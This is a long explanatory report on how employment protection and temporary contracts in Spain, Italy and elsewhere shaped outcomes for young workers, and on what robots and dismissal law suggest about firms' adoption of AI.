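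The working paper also found that the reform made these men more likely to have worked before they turned 20, but that they held more jobs with more interruptions between them. The estimates cover only low-skilled men and probably understate the harm to them. A man who started work in early 1984 could also end up on a temporary contract in his next job, so the comparison captures only the effect of a worse start.

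Italy's 2001 decree allows a broader test because it took effect at different times in different sectors. It applied to a sector only once unions and employers had renewed their national agreement, which happened in 2002 for food workers and in 2005 for small metalworking firms. Daruich and colleagues matched 181 agreements to worker and firm records and compared sectors where the decree already applied with those where it did not yet apply. Unions could have distorted this comparison by delaying agreements where they feared the decree, but most renewals followed the usual timetable.

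The decree did not raise employment. Firms created more temporary jobs, but they also let more workers go when contracts ran out, and most of the new temporary jobs went to people who already had work. Employers became almost a third less likely to convert a temporary job into a permanent one, and 60 percent less likely for workers aged 25 or under. These results are close to the harmful case in Blanchard and Landier's simulations and show no sign of Boeri and Garibaldi's honeymoon effect.

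| Group | Effect of Italy's 2001 decree |
|---|---|
| Workers already on temporary contracts | Earnings fell by about 7 percent, mostly through lower daily pay |
| People who entered work after the decree | Earnings were about 5 percent lower at first, and it took seven years for the gap to close |
| Permanent staff | No significant change in earnings |
| Firms | Profit margins rose by about 8 percent |

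The higher profits came from cheaper labour, since productivity, if anything, fell. Firms that do well usually share some of the gains with their staff, and Daruich and colleagues estimate that temporary workers get only two-thirds as much of those gains as permanent workers do. A firm could therefore save money by moving work to temporary contracts even if temporary workers were no more productive. Insiders neither gained nor lost much, and money moved mainly from young workers to employers.

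According to The Irish Times' *How Spain has taken on the problem of precarious work* (2023), the OECD had concluded by 2018 that widespread temporary work reduced permanent employment and did little to improve disadvantaged groups' chances of a job.

### The pandemic

When Spain locked down in March 2020, firms could suspend jobs under a job-retention scheme called ERTE. Workers remained employed by their firm and received public support until they could return. The scheme covered more than 3.5 million people at its peak in April, and in principle it was open to both temporary and permanent staff.

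Conde-Ruiz, Fernández-Orellana and Pérez-Gutiérrez (2026), in *Labor Market Duality and Unequal Protection*, followed private-sector employees from February to April 2020. They looked at everyone whose job had been interrupted and calculated the share on the scheme:

coverage = workers on the scheme ÷ (workers on the scheme + workers who left employment)

Coverage was 91.5 percent for open-ended contracts and 35.3 percent for fixed-term ones. It was also lower for the young, at 58 percent for those aged 20 to 24 compared with 75 percent for those aged 35 to 49. Among workers with open-ended contracts, the gap between these age groups was smaller, at 88 versus 93 percent. Young people had lower coverage mostly because so many of them were on fixed-term contracts.

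The regressions confirm this. Affected workers aged 35 to 50 were 4 percentage points more likely to be on the scheme than those under 35. The gap disappears after controlling for contract type, and after also controlling for time in the job, the older group is 1.6 points less likely to be covered. Time in the job matters most. Among workers who had been with their employer equally long, those with open-ended contracts were only 1 point more likely to be covered, compared with 44 points before that adjustment. Contract type still matters, because people whose contracts keep ending can't build up years with one employer.

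Many outsiders then missed out on unemployment benefits too. Among people who lost their jobs without being on the scheme, 73 percent of those aged 50 to 65 received benefits or a pension, but only 13 percent of teenagers did. This depended mainly on how long people had paid contributions, and contract type made little difference. The gap between the under-35s and those aged 35 to 50 disappears after accounting for work history. The records do not separate unemployed people who did not qualify from people who were not looking for work, so some of those without benefits may not have been looking.

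Together, the scheme and the benefit system reached 88 percent of affected workers, including 73 percent of those on fixed-term contracts. That was much better than after 2008, but about one in four affected fixed-term workers still received nothing from either.

### Did Spain's 2021 reform make jobs more secure?

In December 2021 the Spanish government agreed a reform with unions and employers that left the cost of ending ordinary open-ended jobs alone and restricted temporary contracts instead. The main changes, which took full effect in April 2022, were these:

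- Firms could no longer hire someone for a specific project, which had allowed temporary contracts of up to three years.
- They could hire temporarily only to replace an absent worker or to cover a rise in activity, normally for up to six months, or for 90 days a year if the rise was predictable.
- A worker became permanent after more than 18 months with a firm within a two-year period. The old threshold was 24 months out of 30.
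- Firms had to pay an extra social security charge on contracts shorter than 30 days.

The reform also widened the use of the *fijo discontinuo*, or intermittent open-ended contract. A beach hotel that opens from April to October can hire a waiter on this contract, suspend it each autumn at no cost and call the same waiter back in spring. The waiter keeps a link to the hotel over the winter but earns no wage from it. The contract has no end date, so it counts as open-ended in the statistics. Before the reform, firms used it mainly for seasonal work. Now they can use it for other intermittent work, and subcontractors and temporary work agencies can use it too.

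Felgueroso and colleagues studied 177,541 people who entered private-sector work before the age of 30. The share who started on a temporary contract fell from 86 percent between 2014 and 2021 to 46 percent in 2022 and 2023. About half of the shift was into regular open-ended contracts and half into intermittent ones.

The effect on job security is harder to measure, because the law changed for every firm at once. Felgueroso and colleagues therefore compared provinces. Some had used temporary contracts more than expected from their mix of industries, so the reform should have affected them more. The table shows how far new entrants in these provinces caught up with those elsewhere.

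| Outcome in the first job | Gap before the reform | Reduction | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any open-ended contract | 7.3 points | 6.4 points | 87% |
| Regular open-ended contract | 7.2 points | 4.0 points | 56% |
| Length of the job | 20.6 days | 8.2 days | 40% |
| Job lasts at least six months | 6.1 points | 2.0 points | 32% |
| Earnings | €1,116 | About €150 | 14% |

The earnings figure is the least certain. The gap in raw average earnings narrowed by 18 percent, and the regression, which uses the logarithm of earnings, would be consistent with a gain larger than 150 euros. The comparison also misses any benefits that all provinces shared. Nationally, the average first job shortened from 100 days to 94 after the reform, while average days worked in the first year rose from 176 to 186. Those averages also reflect other changes, including the recovery from the pandemic and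 a much smaller share of graduates among the entrants.

New entrants' contracts improved more than their job stability did, because open-ended jobs became shorter. The average length of a new entrant's regular open-ended job fell by about 100 days. Roughly 75 percent of these jobs lasted a year before the reform, and fewer than 60 percent did afterwards. Resignations made up about 60 percent of endings both before and after, and the share of dismissals did not rise, but both came sooner. Much of this is to be expected when firms have to offer open-ended contracts for unstable work they used to fill with temporary staff. The change in averages therefore doesn't mean that people who would have had an open-ended job anyway became less secure.

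Other evidence suggests that turnover has stayed high. Felgueroso and colleagues cite a 2025 study of daily records for all social security contributors, which found no significant change in labour turnover. By early 2026 Spain had 31 percent more open-ended employment and 33 percent less temporary employment than in late 2019, according to Felgueroso, Doménech and colleagues (2026), in *Observatorio Trimestral del Mercado de Trabajo*. But expired contracts accounted for about two-thirds of moves from work into unemployment or out of the labour force.

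The reform may have helped young workers in a way that job length doesn't measure. Adrjan, Jessen and Victoria Lanzón (2026), in *Restricting Temporary Contracts Increases Firm-Provided Training*, examined 3.1 million online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They compared occupations that had relied heavily on temporary contracts with those that had not. After the reform, the share of advertisements offering training rose by 4.3 percentage points more in the first group, closing the earlier gap between the groups by 2024. Adrjan and colleagues conclude that firms invest more in people they expect to keep. Firms may not provide the training they advertise, and they may also mention it to attract applicants. If they do provide it, it could be worth more to a young worker than eight extra days in a first job.

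Portugal adopted its own reform in April 2023. Godino, Molina and Suleman report in *Have the labour reforms reduced the temporary employment rate among young workers?* that the share of young workers on temporary contracts fell in both countries after their reforms.

### Was protection to blame, or the loosening of temporary contracts?

Defenders of employment protection can object that these outcomes are evidence against easy temporary contracts and that protected staff had little to do with them. The history of the reforms provides considerable support for this objection.

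| Reform | Rules on temporary contracts | Rules on open-ended contracts | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1984 | Much looser | Unchanged | Temporary share rose from about 10 to over 30 percent |
| Spain, 1994 | Tighter on paper, weakly enforced | Slightly looser | Little change |
| Spain, 1997 | Little changed | Cheaper dismissal and subsidies for some new hires | Small fall in the temporary share |
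| Italy, 2001 | Much looser | Unchanged | More temporary jobs, no gain in employment |
| Spain, 2012 | Little changed | Unfair dismissal pay cut from 45 to 33 days per year | No substantial fall in reliance on temporary contracts |
| Spain, 2021 | Much tighter | Ordinary contracts unchanged | Temporary share fell by about 10 points |

The share of workers on temporary contracts rose and fell sharply after changes to the rules on those contracts. Spain had strict dismissal law before 1984 but few temporary workers. Cuts in protection for permanent jobs changed the share much less, but the cuts were modest. Even after 2012, unfair dismissal cost far more than letting a temporary contract expire, so these reforms don't show what a large cut would have done.

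The simulations of the Great Recession are also fairly favourable to the objection. If Spain had adopted only France's dismissal costs, unemployment would have risen by 1.3 points less. If it had also hired as few people on temporary contracts as France, unemployment would have risen by 3.4 points less. But Bentolila and colleagues point out that cheaper dismissal would itself lead firms to hire more people on open-ended contracts. Their model sets dismissal costs and temporary hiring separately, so it probably understates the effect of dismissal costs.

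Firms also need a reason to use temporary contracts for lasting work. American employers face few limits on temporary contracts but gain little from them, because they can end ordinary jobs almost as easily. Spain's 1997 reform provides mixed evidence for this. It made dismissal cheaper for new open-ended hires under 30, among others, and a 2025 study by Elias and Redondo found that firms moved many young workers from temporary to open-ended contracts. But earlier research on the reform's subsidies found negligible effects. The law also does not explain why some Spanish provinces used temporary contracts far more than others with similar industries and identical rules. Felgueroso and colleagues attribute this difference to employers who face little competition for workers.

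The cost of open-ended jobs probably gave firms a reason to avoid them, and the laws of 1984 and 2001 made that easy. Protecting incumbents did not by itself produce a large class of temporary workers. It did not leave outsiders well off either, as Spain's unemployment rate of over 20 percent in the early 1980s suggests. Still, school dropouts who started work just before the 1984 reform went on to earn more than those who started just after it.

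## When industrial robots arrived, who lost in protected labour markets?

Industrial robots spread through European factories between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s. Their spread is the best-studied earlier case of automation in countries that protect incumbents, partly because researchers can follow the same workers for twenty years, which nobody can yet do for generative AI. Researchers define a robot as a machine that runs without an operator and that firms can reprogramme for several manual tasks, such as welding or packing, so conveyor belts and lifts don't count.

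### Fewer openings in German factories

Germany had more robots per worker than the United States or the rest of Europe, and its social security records show where nearly all private-sector employees worked each year. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used those records to compare 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. Robot counts exist only for whole industries, so they predicted how many robots each region would have gained if every industry had automated at the same pace everywhere:

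predicted exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × national increase in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

Car-making added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers over the period. A region with a fifth of its jobs in an industry that added 100 would score 20 if its other industries added none. The average region scored 4.6. Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have large plants, scored highest.

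A booming industry might buy robots and hire people at the same time, which would hide job losses. Dauth and colleagues therefore used only the part of German robot growth that they could predict from robot growth in the same industries in seven other European countries. They also controlled for computer investment and for trade with China and Eastern Europe.

Robots had no detectable effect on total employment. Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer factory jobs and about two more jobs elsewhere in the local economy, mostly in business services such as IT, cleaning and security. The table breaks down the loss of factory jobs by what factory workers in 2014 had been doing in 1994.

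| Factory workers in 2014 | Change per extra robot per 1,000 workers (% of 1994 factory jobs) |
|---|---|
| Still at their 1994 plant | +0.17 |
| At a different local plant from 1994 | −0.25 |
| Started work after 1994 | −0.25 |
| Not employed in 1994 | −0.09 |
| In another sector or region in 1994 | −0.05 |
| All | −0.47 |

People who already had factory jobs in 1994 account for only about a sixth of the net loss. More of them stayed at their original plants, and fewer moved to other plants. More than half of the loss is factory jobs that young people would otherwise have taken.

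These estimates are less certain than they look, because regions with similar industries tend to prosper or suffer together. After allowing for this, the increase in long stays is still statistically significant, but the total loss of factory jobs and the loss for young entrants are not significant by the usual standard.

More young people took jobs outside manufacturing instead. The estimated gain there is larger than the loss in factories, but just as uncertain. In regions with more robots, the share of workers under 30 with a degree rose and the share with an apprenticeship fell. Dauth and colleagues think it plausible that young people ended up better off in the long run.

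The study followed 720,562 incumbent factory workers who were aged 22 to 44 in 1994 and had been in their jobs for at least two years. It compared industries at the 75th percentile of robot growth (26 more robots per 1,000 workers) with those at the 25th (5.5 more). Over twenty years, workers in the more exposed industries spent 171 more days with their original employer. They spent only about 30 more days in work overall and earned about 3,400 euros less, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Most of the extra time at the original plant was in a different occupation, and the new occupations tended to pay better and involve less routine work.

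Some insiders did lose. The same comparison shows machine operators losing about 41 percent of one year's pay in total over the two decades. Dauth and colleagues also conclude that workers who had to leave their plants suffered significant losses. Their figures show lower earnings at other employers, but this is weak evidence about those who left, because people who stay longer at one plant automatically earn less elsewhere.

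### Was protection the reason?

Dauth and colleagues conclude that strong protection for incumbents shifted the burden of automation onto young people. Dismissal is expensive in Germany, so in their account firms moved existing staff to new tasks and hired fewer newcomers. Because German dismissal law is national, comparing regions cannot test its effect directly, so they compared regions with above-median and below-median union membership in 1993, using membership as a rough measure of how strong incumbents' position was.

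| Change in factory jobs per extra robot per 1,000 workers (% of 1994 factory jobs) | Stronger unions | Weaker unions |
|---|---|---|
| Workers still at their 1994 plant | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| People who started work after 1994 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| All | −0.26 | −0.75 |

Incumbents were more likely to stay where unions were strong, as the theory of insiders predicts. But young people also lost fewer factory jobs in those regions, when they would have lost more if protection had simply shifted the burden from insiders to outsiders. A rough calculation from the margins of error suggests that both regional differences could be due to chance. The German study is therefore much better evidence that employers adjusted through hiring than that protection caused them to do so.

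Slow change would produce much the same pattern even if workers had little protection, because a plant that loses 5 percent of its workers a year to attrition loses nearly two-thirds of them over twenty years. Firms may also have kept staff for their experience.

In the United States, where firms can easily dismiss workers, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced both employment and wages in the most exposed areas. Dauth and colleagues estimate that the loss of factory jobs was about half as large in Germany, and find that new service jobs offset it. Job protection might explain part of the difference, but so might Germany's car industry, since the gains in services came almost entirely from robots in car-making, where exports let firms expand. These comparisons also don't show whether dismissal law slowed robot purchases.

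### Italy, Spain and the Netherlands

Italy had the second-largest stock of robots in Europe, and *Robots and employment* (Dottori, 2020) used similar methods to study it from the early 1990s to 2016. It too found no effect on total employment, and only weak signs of factory job losses. In the same comparison of more and less exposed industries, workers in the more exposed ones spent about eight more working days a year with their original firm. Their pay there was about 1 percent higher, or roughly 53 euros a year. Workers who left spent less time in work if their old industry was heavily exposed, but the difference was under three working days a year.

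The effect on newcomers is clearer. The share of new Italian workers who started in manufacturing fell from 24 percent in 1993 to 16 percent in 2016. Dottori estimates that robots explain about a fifth of that fall, or roughly 1.6 percentage points. He suggests that Italy resembled Germany partly because both countries protect insiders better than newcomers and partly because both have large manufacturing sectors, but he tests neither explanation.

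Young Italians who found jobs at automating firms seem to have done well. *Automation and young workers' job trajectories* (Battisti, Brunetti and colleagues, 2024) tracked 67,709 people aged 15 to 30 from 2018 to mid-2023. Those who had worked for a firm that invested in robots were about 9 percentage points more likely to be employed in a given quarter. The results for big data, connected devices and augmented reality were similar.

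That estimate probably makes automation look better for workers than it was. The study counts people as exposed only from the quarter in which an automating firm employs them, so everyone in the exposed group starts with a job. It also excludes contracts shorter than 90 days, which leaves out many of the least protected workers. For more than a year of the study period, the Italian government banned most layoffs because of the pandemic. Finally, data on the people these firms hired can't show how many others they turned away.

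Studies of individual firms can reach different results from studies of regions or industries. Suppose a car-parts maker buys robots, wins orders and grows from 100 jobs to 110, while a rival without robots shrinks from 100 to 85. A study of the buyer alone would show ten new jobs, even though the industry lost five overall. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found this pattern among Spanish manufacturers, where firms that adopted robots created jobs while competitors without robots lost them. Dottori reports that two research teams found opposite net effects in France.

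An insider's prospects therefore depend a good deal on which firm employs them. Dottori suggests that the workers in his data who stayed longer with their employers may have been at firms that bought robots, while the leavers who lost out may have been at firms that did not. Protection against individual dismissal is of limited use to a worker whose employer is losing customers.

The Dutch evidence is hardest to reconcile with the idea that insiders escape the harm from automation. Bessen, Goos, Salomons and van den Berge studied workers at Dutch firms that invested in automation, a broader category than robots. According to *Robots, skills and temporary jobs* (Damiani, Pompei and Kleinknecht, 2023), the study found that long-serving workers lost their jobs more often. It found no significant displacement among workers with shorter tenures, averaging less than three years.

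The Netherlands protects regular contracts more strictly than Germany does, so weak dismissal law does not explain this. Lewandowski and Szymczak (2024), in *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment*, list OECD scores of 3.24 for the Netherlands and 2.60 for Germany. Dutch rules on temporary contracts score only 0.94. With such a gap in protection, temporary workers should have borne most of the loss.

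Perhaps long-serving Dutch workers did more of the tasks that machines could take over. A later Dutch study of robots by Acemoglu and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. According to Battisti and colleagues, it found that robot adoption had no significant effect on whether workers in general had a job, but people in routine, replaceable work and people with little education earned less and were less likely to be employed. Workers' tasks may have mattered more than the security of their contracts.

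### Did robots increase temporary work?

Firms that adopt robots may let temporary contracts lapse because they need fewer people, or use more of them because they are unsure how many people they will need. Research on Japan by Destefano and colleagues, which Damiani and colleagues cite, found the first pattern, with employers dismissing non-regular workers where robots spread. A falling share of temporary workers can therefore mean that these workers are losing their jobs, as in Spain after 2007.

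Damiani and colleagues examined the contracts of 1.1 million employees in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK in 2006, 2010 and 2014. Ten more robots per 1,000 workers lowered the chance that an employee had a temporary contract by 3 percentage points. When they also accounted for fixed differences between industries, the reduction shrank to 1 to 2 points and appeared only among highly skilled or highly educated workers.

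Whether robots made temporary contracts more or less common depended on how an industry innovates. Carmakers rely on knowledge that their own staff build up over years, and in industries like this, robots made temporary contracts less common among highly skilled workers. Food producers rely more on knowledge from outside, and can train newcomers within a week for some of the work that robots create. In industries like this, robots raised the chance of a temporary contract by one to two percentage points for workers with medium or high skills. The study found no significant effect on low-skilled workers in either type of industry, and no sign that robots affected younger and older workers' contracts differently.

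Those effects are for an increase of ten robots per 1,000 workers, far more than most industries installed. Industries like food added an average of 0.8 over ten years, so the estimates imply a rise in temporary work of only about a tenth of a percentage point. Industries like car-making added 5.7, which implies a fall in temporary work of about one percentage point or less for the highly skilled. The data cover only people with jobs, so they cannot distinguish temporary workers who became permanent from those who left.

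Cuccu and Royuela studied displaced workers in Spain from 2001 to 2017, in unpublished work that Damiani and colleagues summarise. They found that workers who lost jobs to robots got new ones, but at a lower level and more often through temporary agencies. In industries with many robots, low- and medium-skilled workers who lost their jobs were more likely to end up on temporary contracts, while highly skilled workers were not. Some insiders thus became outsiders, which a comparison of entrants and incumbents would miss.

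Lewandowski and Szymczak looked only at working arrangements that people had not chosen: fixed-term or part-time jobs held by people who wanted permanent or full-time ones, and jobs with too few hours. In the 13 EU countries they studied, about 11 percent of workers had such jobs in 2006, and the share rose by two percentage points by 2018. They divided each country's workers into 30 groups by age, sex and education. The share rose more in groups whose work was more exposed to robots, mainly because of fixed-term contracts.

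The result is fragile, because the effect of robots is no longer statistically significant when the Netherlands is excluded. The paper's abstract attributes one to two points of these jobs to robots. But its country-by-country estimates, which also include software and the influence of unions, range from a fall of about half a point in Belgium, Germany and Sweden to a rise of just over 0.6 points in the Netherlands and Greece. Automation explains only about 4 percent of the variation between countries.

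Union membership softened the effect. The estimates imply that the effect disappears in groups where about a fifth of workers belong to a union, although this finding weakens if either Sweden or Romania is left out. Strict dismissal law made no detectable difference, but the test covered only 12 countries, with one score per country, and could easily have missed a real influence. The union finding fits the German comparison, in which young people lost fewer factory jobs where unions were strong. Both results suggest, but do not establish, that collective bargaining and dismissal law may affect outsiders differently.

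### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI research is to track potential entrants and competing firms as well as existing staff and firms that adopt the technology. In Germany and Italy, established workers did reasonably well on average while fewer people entered manufacturing, so a study confined to existing staff would have missed most of the change. Studies that cover only firms adopting AI could repeat the problem in the Spanish example, counting the jobs those firms gain but missing the jobs their competitors lose.

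Firms may adopt AI much faster than they adopted robots. German firms took two decades to install the robots in these studies, which left time for attrition. An office could start using an AI system within months because software doesn't have to be installed on a factory floor. Attrition may then be too slow to avoid dismissals.

Young Germans also had alternatives to factory work. The jobs that replaced it were largely in business services, and more young people took degrees that prepared them for office and professional work. Generative AI is most capable in these areas. Incumbents may face a similar problem, since German plants kept many of them by moving them from routine to more abstract tasks, and AI can do a growing share of those too.

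Many factory workers had representatives who could negotiate over the change. German works councils, which are elected by a workplace's staff to represent them, take part in decisions about how firms organise work and can agree to depart from collective agreements to prevent mass layoffs. Freelance translators and graduates whose first jobs are never created have no works council to represent them.

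Lewandowski and Szymczak also tested whether software and databases, which resemble AI more than industrial robots do, affected involuntary temporary or part-time work. They found no robust effect. But their data end in 2018, when people still did most writing and coding and made most judgements.

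## Does employment protection slow the adoption of AI?

Firms in countries with strict rules on collective dismissal are less likely to use AI. Canton (2026), in *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* ("Dutch dismissal protection can delay AI adoption"), matched a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and elsewhere to the OECD's score for collective dismissals. The regressions use 12,096 observations and control for productivity, industry, firm size, exports and how easily firms say they can find skilled staff.

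| Difference in the chance that a firm uses the technology (percentage points) | AI | Cloud computing | Digital security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country scores one point higher on collective dismissal | −9.5 | −1.9 (not significant) | −9.9 |
| Firm is a start-up | +17.1 | +9.8 | +9.3 |
| Firm is a scale-up (growing fast) | +3.2 | +2.5 | +2.2 |

The first figure comes from a coefficient of −0.095, an average marginal effect. The statistical model estimates how much each firm's chance of using AI would change if its country scored slightly higher, and Canton reports the average of these estimates. If 30 in 100 firms use AI in one country, we would expect about 20 in 100 similar firms to use it in a country that scores one point higher.

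Canton's explanation is that AI usually changes who does what, so a firm has to retrain, move or dismiss people to benefit from it. A firm can, by contrast, move its files to the cloud without changing anyone's job.

### Why large, established firms might hold back

Canton (2026), in *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption*, builds a model around this idea. A firm adopts a technology only if

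gain from the technology ≥ cost of buying and installing it + cost of restructuring the workforce

More productive firms gain more from adopting AI, so adoption is profitable only above a certain level of productivity. Restructuring costs raise that threshold. Some adopting firms grow and others shrink.

A higher threshold for adoption would, on its own, mostly stop weak firms from adopting AI. Highly productive incumbents may not adopt it either if restructuring costs per employee rise with firm size. Suppose an AI system is worth 2,000 euros per employee and costs 50,000 euros to set up. If restructuring costs 1,000 euros per employee, a firm with 100 staff gains 50,000 euros by adopting and a firm with 1,000 staff gains 950,000. But if the larger firm has to negotiate a collective plan that raises its restructuring cost to 2,500 euros per employee, it would lose 550,000 euros by adopting,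 while the smaller firm, which needs no such plan, would still gain.

The survey fits this account. AI use rises more steeply with firm size where dismissal law is lenient, and countries differ much less in AI use among small and medium-sized firms than among large ones. Start-ups have few existing jobs to rearrange, which may explain part of their lead. But they are also ahead in cloud computing and digital security, so part of the lead probably reflects a general readiness to use new technology.

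### What large firms pay to cut jobs

Canton takes restructuring costs from Coatanlem and Coste (2025), in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, who examined about 250 restructuring plans in company accounts and public records. They focused on listed companies and on plans with more than 100 layoffs. For each plan they calculated

cost in months of pay = (restructuring cost ÷ jobs cut) ÷ average monthly salary

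In May 2024, for example, the German chipmaker Infineon announced 500 job cuts in Germany and reported costs of 140 million euros, or 280,000 euros per job. Its average salary was 67,000 euros a year, so cutting each job cost about 50 months' pay. The national averages below give more weight to larger plans.

| Country | Plans used | Average cost (months of pay) |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 12 | 63 |
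| Italy | 16 | 52 |
| France | 15 | 38 |
| Germany | 18 | 31 |
| Netherlands | 17 | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 18 |
| Sweden | 16 | 10 |
| United States | 22 | 7 |
| Denmark | 10 | 3.3 |
| Switzerland | A handful | 2.5 |

These averages are rough. Several Danish and Swedish companies reported no restructuring costs, and Coatanlem and Coste counted them as zero, which lowers their countries' averages. The Swiss figure relies on international plans in which only some of the layoffs were in Switzerland. The Italian figure is about twice what Coatanlem and Coste had seen in their own business experience, perhaps because banks and former state utilities dominate the sample. Dividing costs by a company's average salary also overstates the number of months' salary if the people who leave earn more than average. In *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation*, Coatanlem and Coste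 (2024) had put costs in Western Europe at about ten times the American level. In the newer figures, only Spain comes close to that, and Germany's costs are four to five times the American level. In both works, they argue for making high earners easier to dismiss.

Even so, the gap between Denmark and Italy is too wide for such flaws to explain fully. Costs also vary within countries. In Spain they ranged from 2 months' pay at the energy firm Holaluz to 157 at Vodafone, which supports the assumption that large incumbents pay more. In the Netherlands, the equipment maker Alfen, where one-fifth of the workforce was temporary, cut 15 percent of its jobs at a cost of 3.9 months' pay each. Coatanlem and Coste think it probably let temporary staff go first. An employer with enough outsiders may therefore face low restructuring costs even under strict law, and have little reason to delay adopting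 AI.

By these figures, dismissal at large firms in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain costs more than 18 months' pay, the level at which the employer with twenty surplus clerks switched to a hiring freeze. But AI was still profitable under the freeze unless very few clerks left each year. High restructuring costs are a better explanation for why a firm would avoid dismissals than for why it would do without AI.

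### Is dismissal law the cause?

The digital security result is a problem for Canton's explanation. Encrypting files and blocking intruders should rarely make a clerk redundant, yet the link with dismissal law is as strong as for AI. Canton's article doesn't explain this. The link for AI is 7.6 percentage points stronger than for cloud computing but no stronger than for digital security, so whether AI has an additional link depends on which of the two better represents a technology that needs no restructuring.

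Firms in countries with strict employment protection may be slower to adopt digital technology in general, but then cloud computing should lag too. Firms in different countries may also understand "digital security" differently. And the same drop in percentage points may be proportionally larger for AI, if fewer firms use it. None of these possibilities restores a clear divide between technologies that disrupt jobs and those that don't.

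The number of firms also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Every firm in a country has the same dismissal score, so a thousand more Italian firms would make Italy's adoption rate more precise but add no information about other dismissal laws. Canton's paper covers OECD countries, of which there are 38, so the effect rests on a few dozen national scores at most. Its multilevel model allows for similarities between firms in the same country, but cannot separate the effect of dismissal law from that of other national characteristics the regression leaves out.

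Many such characteristics differ between Denmark and Italy. Canton's controls include firm size and perceived skill shortages, but not management quality or digital infrastructure. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) linked surveys of Danish firms to official records and found that larger firms and those with better digital infrastructure adopted more AI. Firms with more science and engineering graduates were more likely to use technologies such as machine learning, while those with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. Across 35 European countries, Henseke found that exposed workers were most likely to use AI where computer use was widespread. Among countries with similar computer use, exposed workers were more likely to use AI in those with more workplace training.

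Denmark combines easy dismissal with generous benefits and retraining, so we can't tell from its high adoption of AI what easy dismissal would do alone. Union membership is also high, at 58 percent of staff in the average Danish firm with at least five employees.

### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on who answers and what counts as AI. The table shows results collected or compared in *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), except for the Danish figure, which Pulito and colleagues report.

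| Survey | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, early 2025 | Firm with at least 10 staff uses any of eight listed technologies | EU 20%, Germany 26%, Denmark 42% |
| Eurostat, early 2025 | Firm uses AI to produce goods or services | EU 4%, Sweden 9% |
| US Census Bureau, early 2025 | Firm used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services | US 7% |
| US Census Bureau, November 2025 | Firm uses AI in any business function | US 17% |
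| Senior executives, reported in 2026 | Firm uses AI | Germany 65%, US 78% |
| Workers, January to February 2026 | Person uses generative AI for their job | US 43%, six European countries 32% |

The executives' figures are much higher partly because they are weighted toward large employers. Without that weighting, the American figure falls from 78 to 69 percent. The survey also included too many large firms and asked executives about their own AI use first, which may have influenced their answers about the firm. Eurostat's list of technologies probably prompts people to remember uses that a general question would miss. Bick and colleagues estimate that about 34 percent of American firms would have counted as users on Eurostat's broad definition in 2025, double the share the Census Bureau found later that year.

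Canton puts Dutch AI use at about 13 percent of firms, below other European countries, and asks whether dismissal law explains the lag. Eurostat's survey puts the Dutch figure at about 34 percent, well above the EU average, so by that measure the Netherlands does not lag. It is also ahead of Germany in the survey, although the OECD scores Dutch protection of regular contracts as stricter than Germany's.

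Americans use AI more than Europeans overall. They spent 5.2 percent of their working hours using it in early 2026, more than three times the share in Germany, France or Italy. Bick and colleagues attribute 55 percent of the gap in worker adoption to differences in the mix of workers and firms, mainly in occupation, industry and firm size. Differences in whether employers encourage staff to use AI account for nearly all of the rest. Dismissal law can therefore explain little of the gap directly, but it could still reduce how much employers encourage AI use, because a manager who cannot reorganise a department has less reason to promote tools that would make reorganising worthwhile.

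### Comparing industries within countries

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Productivity Institute in Manchester, deal with national differences more convincingly. Using Eurostat data on 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025, they asked whether the gap in AI use between high- and low-turnover industries within a country is larger where dismissal law is strict. They measured staff turnover in the United States, so that European law could not have influenced it. Anything that affects all of a country's industries equally, such as its general level of digital skill, does not change the gap.

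Where the law was strict, high-turnover industries had fewer firms using at least three AI technologies than one would otherwise expect. The result held when the researchers left out countries or industries one at a time. But they found no significant effect on the share of firms using no AI, which is closer to what Canton measured. The two studies' findings therefore differ on whether protection keeps firms from starting to use AI, but may be consistent on whether it limits how extensively firms use it.

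Cette and colleagues find that protection matters most in industries with high turnover. This also fits poorly with the idea that firms wait for people to leave, which implies that protection matters most where turnover is low. Their explanation is that firms in high-turnover industries need to change their workforce more often and so run into dismissal rules more often. However, American turnover includes many layoffs, and the same industry may lose fewer people each year in Italy. A measure of voluntary departures in each European country would be a better test of attrition.

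The design also removes any effect that dismissal law has on all industries alike, so it can't measure how much the law reduces a country's overall AI use.

Other influences seem at least as important. Firms used more AI in industries that had invested more in management, digital training and computing specialists. When Eurostat asked firms why they had not adopted AI, close to a fifth gave reasons such as lack of expertise, unsuitable data or incompatible equipment, and only about 4 percent said it cost too much. Eurostat's list of eight reasons did not include dismissal law, so the survey doesn't measure how many managers consider it a barrier.

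AI use was also higher in industries with more workers aged 25 to 49 than in those with more people under 25 or over 50. Where the share of workers aged 25 to 49 was one percentage point higher, the share of firms using at least three AI technologies was roughly one point higher. The pattern was much weaker in industries whose work is highly exposed to AI. Removing age from the analysis left the link between dismissal law and AI use unchanged, although age might have explained part of it because strict protection tends to keep older workers in their jobs.

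### Evidence from earlier technologies

Most studies of older technologies suggest that employment protection delays adoption. Traverso and colleagues, for example, found a link between strict dismissal law and fewer robots. *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation*, a working paper published by the Dutch central bank, reaches a similar conclusion about information technology. In its model, firms avoid risky new technology if they can't easily cut staff when it fails, which helps explain why Europe fell behind the United States from the mid-1990s.

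That risk is smaller for rented AI, unless the firm has to reorganise a department before it knows whether the system works.

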